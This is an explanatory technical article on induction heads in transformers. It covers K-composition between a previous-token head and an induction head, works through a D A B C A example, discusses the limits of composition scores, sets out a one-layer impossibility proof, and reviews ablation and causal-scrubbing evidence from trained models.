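# Induction heads and K-composition: how interpretability methods represent a mechanism that spans two layers

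## Attention heads, the residual stream and the pattern that induction heads complete

An induction head is a part of a transformer that continues repeated text. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's large language models. When a word appears a second time, the head finds what followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to produce that again. Induction heads are well studied in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. The mechanism depends on two heads in different layers, which makes it a good test for any method meant to describe how a transformer computes.

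*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, continued with "Sally". Many names can follow "Aunt", so the model has to get this one from earlier in the text.

If A stands for "Aunt" and B for "Sally", the behaviour is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define an induction head by two conditions, which they check on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend back to tokens that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the model's score for the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens make the test hard because knowing which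 words usually go together doesn't help. A head that meets both conditions can also reproduce whole passages, since each token it supplies becomes the next A. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat on the mat" one token at a time.

Olsson and colleagues stress that the rule applies whatever A and B are, so the head is not a stored table of common word pairs. *Induction heads*, an illustrated walkthrough, gives the example of a person who is not in the training data. After one mention of the full name, the model can supply the surname from the first name alone.

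In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) discovered induction heads in two-layer transformers and found none in one-layer transformers. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) still treat the two-layer mechanism as particularly important for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up new associations from its input without changing its weights. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) report induction heads throughout the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely, for example "aunt" with "uncle".

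### The residual stream

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries in the models of Elhage and colleagues. Each token occupies a numbered position, and an embedding matrix maps it to a vector, a list of numbers of length $d_{\text{model}}$. This length ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

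From then on the model keeps one running vector per position, and this is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. If $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, one block of the network does this:

$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \sum_h h(x)_i, \qquad x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \text{MLP}(x_i)$$

The sum runs over the attention heads $h$ in the block's attention layer. The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original number of entries. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next.

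An MLP layer processes each position separately. Only attention layers move information from one position to another, and in language models of this type, each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. So if "Sally" near the start of a text affects the prediction at the end, at least one attention head moved that information.

Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the vector at any point is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have written. A late layer can therefore read what an early layer wrote, even with many layers in between, unless something has cancelled it on the way. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and the useful things to look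 for are directions and subspaces.

(Real transformers also normalise the vector each time a layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that operation into the neighbouring weight matrices, which leaves a single scaling factor per position. The formulas below omit it.)

### Inside one attention head

The heads in a layer run independently and in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. A typical model in the 2021 study had twelve heads per layer, each using vectors of length $d_{\text{head}} = 64$, so its residual stream had 768 dimensions.

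A head has four weight matrices. Three of them read from the residual stream and produce, at every position, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$. Here $i$ is the position that receives information and $j$ the position it might come from. The score is thus a product of two linear readings of the residual stream, one taken at each end. (Most implementations also divide it by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, a constant that changes nothing in the argument.)

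Softmax then converts the scores for one receiving position into weights that are positive and sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. Suppose that at the second "Aunt" a head has scores of 4 for "Sally", 1 for "visiting" and 0 for "loved". If we ignore all other positions, the weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If the score of "visiting" rises to 4 as well, the weight on "Sally" falls to about 0.50, although the score of "Sally" has not changed. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged. A score therefore only partly explains where a head attends, because the weight also depends on the scores of the competing positions.

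Finally, the head takes the weighted sum of the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and its fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the result back to the full width of the residual stream, giving $h(x)_i = W_O r_i$.

The computation described so far gives a head no information about the order of positions, and models supply it in different ways. The models of Elhage and colleagues add a position signal to the vectors just before $W_Q$ and $W_K$ act on them. A head can then favour a fixed offset, such as one position back, while the residual stream itself stays free of position information.

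### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

Queries and keys only ever matter through their dot product, and values only through what $W_O$ makes of them. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply the matrices together in pairs:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K, \qquad s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$$

$$W_{OV} = W_O W_V, \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

$W_{QK}$, the QK circuit, sets where the head attends. $W_{OV}$, the OV circuit, sets what the head moves from there. (Elhage and colleagues also use these two names when they multiply in the embedding and unembedding matrices to get a table over tokens.) In the "Aunt Sally" example, an induction head's QK circuit has to produce a high score between the second "Aunt" and the position of "Sally", and its OV circuit has to turn the vector at "Sally" into an output that raises the logit of "Sally".

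The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is fixed. If the vector at "Sally" is a sum of several parts, the score is the sum of the scores each part would get alone, and the same is true for the query vector. We can therefore split a score exactly into contributions from these parts, but we can't do the same for an attention weight because the softmax is not additive.

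Every head uses both circuits at once, but Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that the two can be studied separately. They imagine running the model on a text and recording every head's attention pattern, then running it again with the recorded patterns in place of the ones it would compute. With the patterns fixed, each head is a linear map, and in a model without MLP layers the logits become a linear function of the tokens. Apart from normalisation, all the nonlinearity in such a model comes from computing the patterns. One can therefore study what the heads move while taking the patterns as given, and separately study how the patterns arise.

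Because of this separation, an analysis with frozen attention can trace "Sally" from its position to the output but can't explain why the head attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting". The omission is larger in a model with several layers, because a later head's QK circuit acts on a residual stream to which earlier heads have already added. Some of the earlier heads' effects appear only in the later head's attention pattern.

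### Features, superposition and rank-one matrices

The coordinates of the residual stream mean nothing by themselves, so interpretability researchers describe its contents with features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (the vectors that the network computes as it runs), usually with a meaning one can name, such as "this token is a first name". An activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is active. A feature is sparse if it is inactive on most inputs, as "first name" is on most tokens. Researchers find features with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers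 three working definitions and does not firmly commit to any of them.

The dictionaries are large because models seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks and showed that whether a model uses these extra directions depends on how sparse the features are. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it kept only the two most important ones. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way can interfere with each other. In a regular pentagon, one active feature also registers at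 0.31 of its strength along each neighbouring direction, and the network needs a nonlinearity to filter that out. Sparse features are rarely active at the same time, so the benefit of storing more of them often outweighs the interference.

Those were toy networks, and the 2022 paper says it is unclear how far the results carry over to real ones. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) find strong superposition in all four families of open language models that they examined. They note that a model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. Interference is much milder at that scale than in a pentagon. By the geometric bound they use, when directions far outnumber the $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two directions cannot fall below roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is about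 0.016 for $m = 4096$.

Weights can also be decomposed, usually into rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is the outer product $u v^{\top}$ of two vectors, whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $u_a v_b$. Multiplying it by a vector $x$ gives $(v \cdot x)\,u$, so the output is always a multiple of $u$, scaled by how much of $x$ lies along $v$. If $u = (2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 3)$, the input $(1, 1)$ has a dot product of 4 with $v$, so the output is $(8, 4)$. The input $(3, -1)$ has a dot product of zero with $v$, so the output is zero.

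Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number of them needed. For the head described above, $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ each have 768 rows and columns but a rank of at most 64, since everything passes through vectors of length 64. The sum is not unique. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix splits into rank-one parts in infinitely many ways, one for every pair of perpendicular unit vectors. A method that decomposes weights therefore needs another criterion for choosing a split. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for a set of parts in which only a few are necessary on any one input. They allow more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so that the parts can act on features in superposition.

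### A mechanism that spans two layers

At the second "Aunt", the induction head has to give a high score to the position of "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it. But the embedding of "Sally" contains nothing about "Aunt". In a one-layer model, the score can depend only on the two tokens and their positions. Elhage and colleagues (2021) found that heads in such models copy more crudely, by attending to tokens that could plausibly come next based on general statistics. With two layers, a previous-token head in the earlier layer can write "the token before this one was Aunt" into the residual stream at "Sally", and the induction head uses that information to compute its keys. This link is called K-composition. Elhage and colleagues warn that anyone who looked only at the induction head's attention pattern would misunderstand what the previous-token head is for.

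Current methods divide a network in other ways. Sparse dictionaries split the activations at a chosen point into features. Attribution graphs draw edges between features on a single prompt, and Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic originally computed those edges with the attention patterns frozen. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts. Bushnaq and colleagues favour it because activation-based methods replace the network's functions with simpler ones of a different form, which makes their explanations hard to relate to the actual weights. But the link between the two heads runs from the OV circuit of one, through the residual stream, into the QK circuit of the other, and it takes effect only through a softmax. How does that link appear when a method divides the network by activation, edge or matrix?

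## K-composition step by step, with a worked example

One product of weight matrices links the two heads, and it appears when the later head's attention score is written out in full. The example model has two attention layers, no MLP layers and, to begin with, one head in each layer. Superscripts mark the layer, so $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ is the OV circuit of the earlier head and $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ is the QK circuit of the later one.

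### The later head's score, written out

Let $x_j$ be the embedding at position $j$. The first head adds an output $o_j$ to it, so the second head reads $x_j + o_j$, where

$$o_j = W_{OV}^{(1)} \sum_{l \le j} A^{(1)}_{jl}\, x_l$$

The score is bilinear and each side now has two parts, so it splits exactly into four terms:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{(2)} x_j \;+\; x_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{(2)} o_j \;+\; o_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{(2)} x_j \;+\; o_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{(2)} o_j$$

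The first term depends only on the tokens at the two positions, and it is the only term in a one-layer model. The earlier head's output enters through the key in the second term (K-composition), through the query in the third (Q-composition), and through both in the fourth.

Substituting the definition of $o_j$ into the second term gives

$$\sum_{l \le j} A^{(1)}_{jl}\; x_i^{\top} \left( W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \right) x_l$$

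If the first head attends exactly one position back, $A^{(1)}_{jl}$ is 1 for $l = j-1$ and 0 otherwise, and only one term of the sum survives:

$$x_i^{\top} \left( W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \right) x_{j-1}$$

The score for attending to position $j$ now depends on the token at position $j-1$, and the head attends to $j$ when that token matches the current one. For this to work, the product in brackets has to give a high value whenever $x_i$ and $x_{j-1}$ are embeddings of the same token. A positive multiple of the identity matrix would do that for all tokens. Elhage and colleagues call products of this kind virtual weights, since they connect two layers although neither layer stores them. Inspecting $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ or $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ alone reveals only half of the comparison.

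The score in a real model has more terms. With twelve heads in the first layer, the query side and the key side each have thirteen parts, giving 169 terms. Some of the terms with an earlier head on both sides may also be useful. Elhage and colleagues mention two-layer models that develop a head attending slightly further back than the previous token. They presume that this head allows a longer match, in which the token before the current one must also match the token two places before the source. Normalisation leaves a scaling factor at each position, which preserves the proportions among that position's terms but can shift its score relative to those of other positions.

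### Q-composition, V-composition and matching by position

Written out in the same way, the Q-composition term is

$$\sum_{m \le i} A^{(1)}_{im}\; x_m^{\top} \left( W_{OV}^{(1)\top} W_{QK}^{(2)} \right) x_j$$

Here the earlier head has moved information to position $i$, where the later head forms its query, instead of position $j$, where it forms a key.

V-composition leaves the later head's attention pattern alone and changes what the head moves. The part of the later head's output that came through the earlier head is

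$$\sum_{l} \left( A^{(2)} A^{(1)} \right)_{il}\, W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_l$$

This has the same form as the output of a single head, with $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ as its pattern and $W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$ as its OV circuit, so Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. K- and Q-composition don't reduce to a single head in this way because their terms are inside the softmax. Of the three, only V-composition remains visible when attention is frozen.

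Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick study one case each of K-, V- and Q-composition in *Talking Heads* (2024), using GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model. Their K-composition case is a previous-token head feeding an induction head. The other two cases come from sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". One head detects that "John" is a repeat. Later "inhibition" heads read this signal through their values, which is V-composition. They then alter the query of a head that copies names, so that it attends less to "John", which is Q-composition.

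A model can also complete a repeated pattern through Q-composition, by matching positions. The first head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and copies its position number forward. The later head builds a query from that number plus one, and so attends to the token just after the first "Aunt". *Induction heads* calls this pointer arithmetic and notes that such heads seem to form less easily. The first head can copy a position number only if it is in the residual stream, so this variant isn't directly available in Elhage and colleagues' models or in models with rotary attention, a popular position scheme. A transformer could in principle work out positions itself and use them this way, but the walkthrough's author knew of no evidence that any does.

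### The sequence D A B C A

In this example, the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the text is D A B C A. Each residual vector has eight coordinates, split into two slots of four. The "current token" slot has a 1 in the coordinate for the token at that position and 0 elsewhere. The "previous token" slot starts as all zeros.

Head 1 attends exactly one position back, except at the first position, where it can only attend to itself. It copies the current slot of the position it attends to into the previous slot of the position it writes to. Head 2 gives a score of 8 when the query's current token equals the key's previous token, and 0 otherwise. With $I$ for the four-by-four identity matrix, and the current slot listed first, the matrices are

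$$W_{OV}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^{(2)} = 8\begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} = 8\begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The product compares one current token with another, although $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ by itself compares a current token with a previous one. The whole score comes from K-composition because the other three terms are zero. The embeddings have nothing in their previous slots for the key to read, and head 1 writes nothing into the current slot, the only place the query reads.

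From the last A, the second head computes the following:

| Position | Token | Previous slot after head 1 | Score | Attention weight | Weight if the record at B is erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.2 |
| 2 | A | D | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.2 |
| 3 | B | A | 8 | 0.9987 | 0.2 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.2 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.2 |

The weight on B is $e^8/(e^8+4) \approx 0.9987$. If head 2's OV circuit copies the current slot of each position it attends to into the logits, it adds 0.9987 to B, 0.0007 to A (which occurs twice) and 0.0003 each to C and D, so the model predicts B.

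If we now set the previous slot at position 3 to zero, which erases the record of the A, all five scores are 0 and the attention on B falls to 0.2. Head 2 then adds 0.4 to the logit of A and 0.2 to each of the others. A gets the largest increase because it is the most frequent token in the text. The erased record had affected the prediction only by changing where head 2 attends, since head 2 does not move the record itself to the output. In a model that used the positional variant, the same erasure would change nothing, because that variant keeps its record at the last A.

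At the first position, head 1 attends to that same position, so it records D as the token before D. If the text ended in D instead of A, positions 1 and 2 would both score 8 and share the attention.

### The composition score and its limits

To find pairs of heads that compose, Elhage and colleagues use a score computed from the weights alone. For K-composition it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

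where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Q- and V-composition scores use $W_{QK}^{(2)\top}W_{OV}^{(1)}$ and $W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$ in the numerator, with the matching norms below. A score of zero means that the later head reads nothing from the directions the earlier head writes to, and the maximum is 1.

In the example, $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ has four entries of 8 and a norm of 16, $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ has four entries of 1 and a norm of 2, and their product has a norm of 16, so the score is $16/(16 \times 2) = 0.5$. The two heads fit together perfectly, but a perfect match across $r$ equally strong directions scores $1/\sqrt{r}$, and here $r$ is 4. For heads of rank 64, a perfect match of this kind would score 0.125. Unrelated random matrices score about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}$, or 0.036 in a model with 768 dimensions, which is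 why Elhage and colleagues by default subtract the value expected for random matrices.

Even a score well above that baseline is weak evidence for an induction circuit. Several changes to the example would leave it at exactly 0.5:

- Reduce the 8 to 2. The attention on B drops to 0.65.
- Change the 8 to −8. The head now avoids B.
- Let head 2 match each token with a different one, for example A in the query with B in the record. The last A then attends to C.
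- Let head 1 attend three positions back. The score doesn't involve its attention pattern at all.

Elhage and colleagues deal with the sign and the mismatch by looking at eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales the directions it leaves in place. If the product matches each token with itself, its eigenvalues should be mostly positive. In the example, the nonzero eigenvalues are all 8. With the sign flipped they are all −8, and if each token matches the next one in a cycle, they sum to zero. In the induction heads of their two-layer model, the eigenvalues were mostly positive. A large composition score doesn't imply positive eigenvalues, so this result was a separate check on the theory. They still regard the eigenvalues as a working summary of matching rather than a proof of it.

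The score can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. Suppose head 1 writes its record of A at a tenth of the strength and head 2 reads that coordinate ten times as strongly. Every attention score stays the same, but the two norms in the denominator become about 81.2 and 1.73, and the composition score falls to 0.11. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) raise a more general objection in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They object that the score depends on how a model divides a product between its two factors, and that it gives most weight to the directions with the largest singular values (how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions). They also find that the score changes substantially when researchers apply routine simplifications to the weights before analysing them.

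These weaknesses show up in trained models. Merullo and colleagues report that heads known to interact in GPT-2 small don't reliably score higher than random heads. They got a much clearer signal in their Q- and V-composition cases by splitting each head's matrices into rank-one parts with the singular value decomposition and scoring the parts. This didn't work for K-composition, the kind that induction heads need. In a small two-layer model, Yamagiwa and colleagues paired each of two previous-token heads with the strongest induction head and found a high composition score for only one pair.

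Their alternative, the projection kernel, compares the subspace that one head writes to with the subspace that another reads from, regardless of how strongly they write or read. It was high for both pairs and low for all the others. In the D A B C A example it equals 4, the maximum, and the rescaling above doesn't change it. But it would also equal 4 if head 2 matched A with B, because it doesn't use the query weights. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) uses two measures, one for the overlap of the main subspaces and one for the strength of the product's diagonal. The second would detect that mismatch. None of these measures accounts for the first head's attention pattern or the softmax in the second.

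Composition scores can easily mislead, as they did in Elhage and colleagues' own diagram. A bug in their software reordered the matrices before taking the norm. In a correction, co-author Chris Olah explains that the resulting quantity measured how much of an induction head's query is built from the subspace that the previous-token head had copied from one position to the next. Because this is specific to induction, the diagram showed a single clean link. The corrected diagram keeps that link but adds others, showing that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

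### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the attention score from the last A to position 3 is the same for D A B C A as for A D B C A, even though the correct next token is B in the first text and D in the second. The head can attend to the earlier A, but the only token it can read there is A. A one-layer model could succeed only by combining many such readings, and a proof shows how quickly their number or size must grow.

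Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task as follows. At every position, the model must output the token that came right after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. They prove that a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision can do this on texts of length $n$ only if

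$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to $n$. Their proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate.

Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$ and wants to know the bit $f_{i^*}$. Alice can send him one message, without knowing which bit he wants. The message must be at least $k$ bits long, because with fewer bits two different strings would share the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them at a position where they differ.

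They now build a text together. Alice puts her bits in the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions, with a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others. The text ends with another question mark. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and $i^* = 2$, the text is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 0 1 ?. The token after the first question mark is $f_2 = 0$, so a model that solves the induction task outputs the bit Bob wants.

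To compute that output, Bob needs Alice's share of each head's output at the last position, which is a weighted average of values over all positions. They both know the query, because it comes from the final question mark. In a single layer, the key and value at each of Alice's positions depend only on her own bit and the position, so she can compute her share without knowing Bob's tokens. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her values, which takes $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of her part of the softmax denominator, which takes one more. Bob combines these with his own share to get the head's output. With about $p$ bits per number, the message takes some constant times $hmp$ bits. Since it lets Bob recover any of Alice's $k$ bits, it must be at least $k$ bits long, where $k = (n-1)/2$.

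With two layers, Alice can no longer work out her share alone. After a previous-token head has run, K-composition makes the key at each of her positions depend also on the token before it, which only Bob knows, so the argument fails. A tiny two-layer model can do the induction task. Sanford and colleagues cite constructions in which the number of heads and the dimension stay constant while the precision grows only with $\log n$, provided that the vocabulary has no more than $n$ tokens. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) gives evidence that no argument of the same kind could yield a similar bound for two layers. For any way of dividing a text between Alice and Bob, some small two-layer transformer can check whether their parts are identical, but Alice and Bob could not do this with a short message.

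*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that bounds of this type trade heads, dimension and precision against each other. They don't show that a given number of heads must fail however wide and precise the heads are. The theorem also describes growth with text length, so it doesn't rule out a particular one-layer model doing the job on texts of ordinary length. In a typical model of Elhage and colleagues, $hm$ is 12 × 768 = 9,216, which exceeds the context of 2,048 tokens even without counting precision. Their finding that one-layer models contained no induction heads is therefore a separate, empirical result. The theorem does establish that a single layer would have to be very large to do the job on long texts.

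### Five things a full account has to state

A complete explanation of the circuit has to include five things, all of which appear in the example. An explanation can be right about one of them and leave out another.

1. What the first head writes. At B's position, head 1 writes "A" into the previous-token slot. The destination matters as much as the content, since a copy of A in a slot that head 2 doesn't read would leave the attention on B at 0.2.

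2. Why the first head looks one position back. The example simply assumes that it does, but a real head needs a rule for it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, gives one in which the query at position $i$ is $(i-1,\, 1)$ and the key at position $j$ is $(2j,\, -j^2)$. From position 5, the scores for positions 1 to 5 are then 7, 12, 15, 16 and 15. The highest is at position 4, but softmax gives it a weight of only 0.57 until one scales the scores up. Multiplying them by 8 brings it to 0.999. The models of Elhage and colleagues use sine waves to signal position, and there the QK circuit can select a fixed offset by rotating them. If head 1 looked two positions back, everything else in the example could stay the same and the last A would attend to C.

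3. The match between query and key. Head 2 compares the query's current token with the key's previous token, and its score is high only when the two agree. It isn't enough to say that the query contains A and that the record at B matters. If head 2 read the current slot on the key side instead, the last A would attend to the two As in the text.

4. The competition between positions. B receives 0.9987 of the attention because its score is 8 and the other four are 0. In a text of 2,048 tokens with one match, the same score of 8 would earn a weight of only 0.59, and a weight of 0.99 would take a score of about 12.2. In general, *The Transformer Cookbook* bounds the total error in the weights by $2ne^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the gap between the best score and the rest, so the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the length. Ties matter too. In D A B A C A, B and C both score 8 and get about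 half each, and a head that should prefer the more recent one needs an extra term that grows with position. When nothing matches, the example head spreads its attention evenly, whereas the induction heads of Elhage and colleagues attend to a special token at the start of the text.

5. That one rule serves every token. If the text were D A B C B, the last B would attend to C with the same weight of 0.9987, because the factor of 8 multiplies a whole identity matrix. Muşat and colleagues prove that something similar holds throughout training in a simplified two-layer model, which starts from zero weights and learns from data with no preferred directions. Each block of its weight matrices stays a multiple of the identity, a multiple of a fixed shift between positions, or a sum of the two. There are 19 such multipliers, and the three that grow large set the step back by one position, the match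 and the output. A single number thus controls the match for all tokens. On the text D A B C A, a head that could match only A would produce the same attention from the last A, and even the composition score would be 0.5. To tell the two apart, one has to try other texts or examine the product of the weights.

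## Evidence that trained models use the two-head mechanism

The D A B C A model uses K-composition because we built it that way. There is strong evidence that small trained models without MLP layers also use it, but the evidence is weaker for larger models.

Elhage and colleagues studied one two-layer model. One head in its first layer attended mainly to the previous token, and less strongly to the current token and the one two places back. Several second-layer heads read its output through their keys. On a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, these second-layer heads attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier copy. The researchers also removed the effect of all V-composition, which made little difference to the loss (the penalty for assigning a low probability to the actual next token). But neither experiment interrupted the link between the first-layer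 head and the second-layer heads to see whether induction would stop.

### Giving one-layer models a shifted key

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Early in training, over a window of about 2.5 billion tokens, this measure rose from under 0.15 nats (units of log-probability using natural logarithms) to about 0.4 in every model with more than one layer. Induction heads appeared in the same window. The timing alone doesn't show that they caused the improvement, since other kinds of composition could have formed at the same time.

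To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key from the position before:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma\, k_j + (1-\sigma)\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own value of $\sigma$, between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training.

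The smear replaces the previous-token head. If $\sigma$ is close to 0 in the D A B C A example, the key at B is almost entirely the key of A, so a single head can find B by matching its query with A. The proof that a one-layer model must be very large to do induction also no longer applies, because Alice's keys now depend on Bob's tokens.

The experiment shows that one-layer models were missing keys that carry information about the preceding token. It doesn't show how ordinary two-layer models get that information into their keys, or whether larger models rely on the same mechanism throughout training. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation.

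### What the ablations removed

Ablating a head means removing its output and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on models with one to six layers. In the models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Ablating most other heads increased the in-context learning score. They attribute this increase to damage to ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens that the model can predict only from context. They consider the results for small models with MLP layers only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, and they did no ablations on their full-scale models.

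These ablations provide less evidence about the previous-token head. In their main results, Olsson and colleagues used "pattern-preserving" ablations, which remove a head's contribution to what later heads move but keep its contribution to where they attend. K-composition affects only where the later head attends, so ablating head 1 this way in the D A B C A model wouldn't change the prediction, whereas a full ablation would spread head 2's attention evenly over all five positions. The pattern-preserving results are therefore good evidence that induction heads matter, but they don't show where those heads get their keys.

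### Testing the simple story at Redwood Research

Adam Scherlis and his colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the attention patterns in two-layer attention-only models by replacing the heads' attention scores with idealised versions. Scherlis described the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Making the previous-token head attend exactly one position back recovered 99% of the loss difference that ablating it caused. Making the induction head attend to exact [A][B] … [A] matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%.

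The weights also resembled those of the worked example. The previous-token head copied information into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK circuit mapped it back to the usual token embedding.

A second test at Redwood used causal scrubbing, a method for checking claims about which inputs matter to a computation. The researcher specifies the paths that should matter and feeds every other path activations from an unrelated text. If the claim is right, the loss should stay the same. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, including one previous-token head and two induction heads. The test covers only predictions that follow tokens for which induction is often useful. The loss on these predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when both induction heads received an unrelated text. The percentages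 below show how much of that increase each hypothesis avoids.

| What the induction heads are assumed to read | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story: queries and values from the embeddings, keys from the previous-token head | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. The same tokens, but also through the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. As 1, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
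| 3. As 2, with the previous-token head and three others left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, with those three others treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. As 4, with some exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the last figure is close to the product of the other three, so the errors in the three parts seem to compound almost independently. The simple account fits the queries least well.

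Much of what the simple story left out was the same information reaching the induction heads by other routes. Several first-layer heads attend to the current token or to earlier copies of it. At the token " Democratic", for example, one head attended to every occurrence of that token in the text. Since all the copies have the same embedding, the head's output is about the same as if it had attended only to the current one. The induction heads appear to read the current token partly through these outputs. Including these routes accounts for 37 percentage points of the improvement from the simple story to hypothesis 5 (27 at the first step and 10 at the fourth).

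Another 14 points came from letting queries and keys use the last three tokens, which extends the algorithm. The final 3 points came from irregularities in the previous-token head. For instance, in "I've" the head skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". Hypothesis 3 scores highest but is less informative, because it leaves four first-layer heads intact without explaining what they do.

The 35% therefore means that this model also uses other paths, and that replacing them with material from an unrelated text does a lot of damage. It doesn't mean that the two-head mechanism is mostly wrong. When the Redwood researchers asked some of the people who wrote *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to guess the result, their guesses were roughly right.

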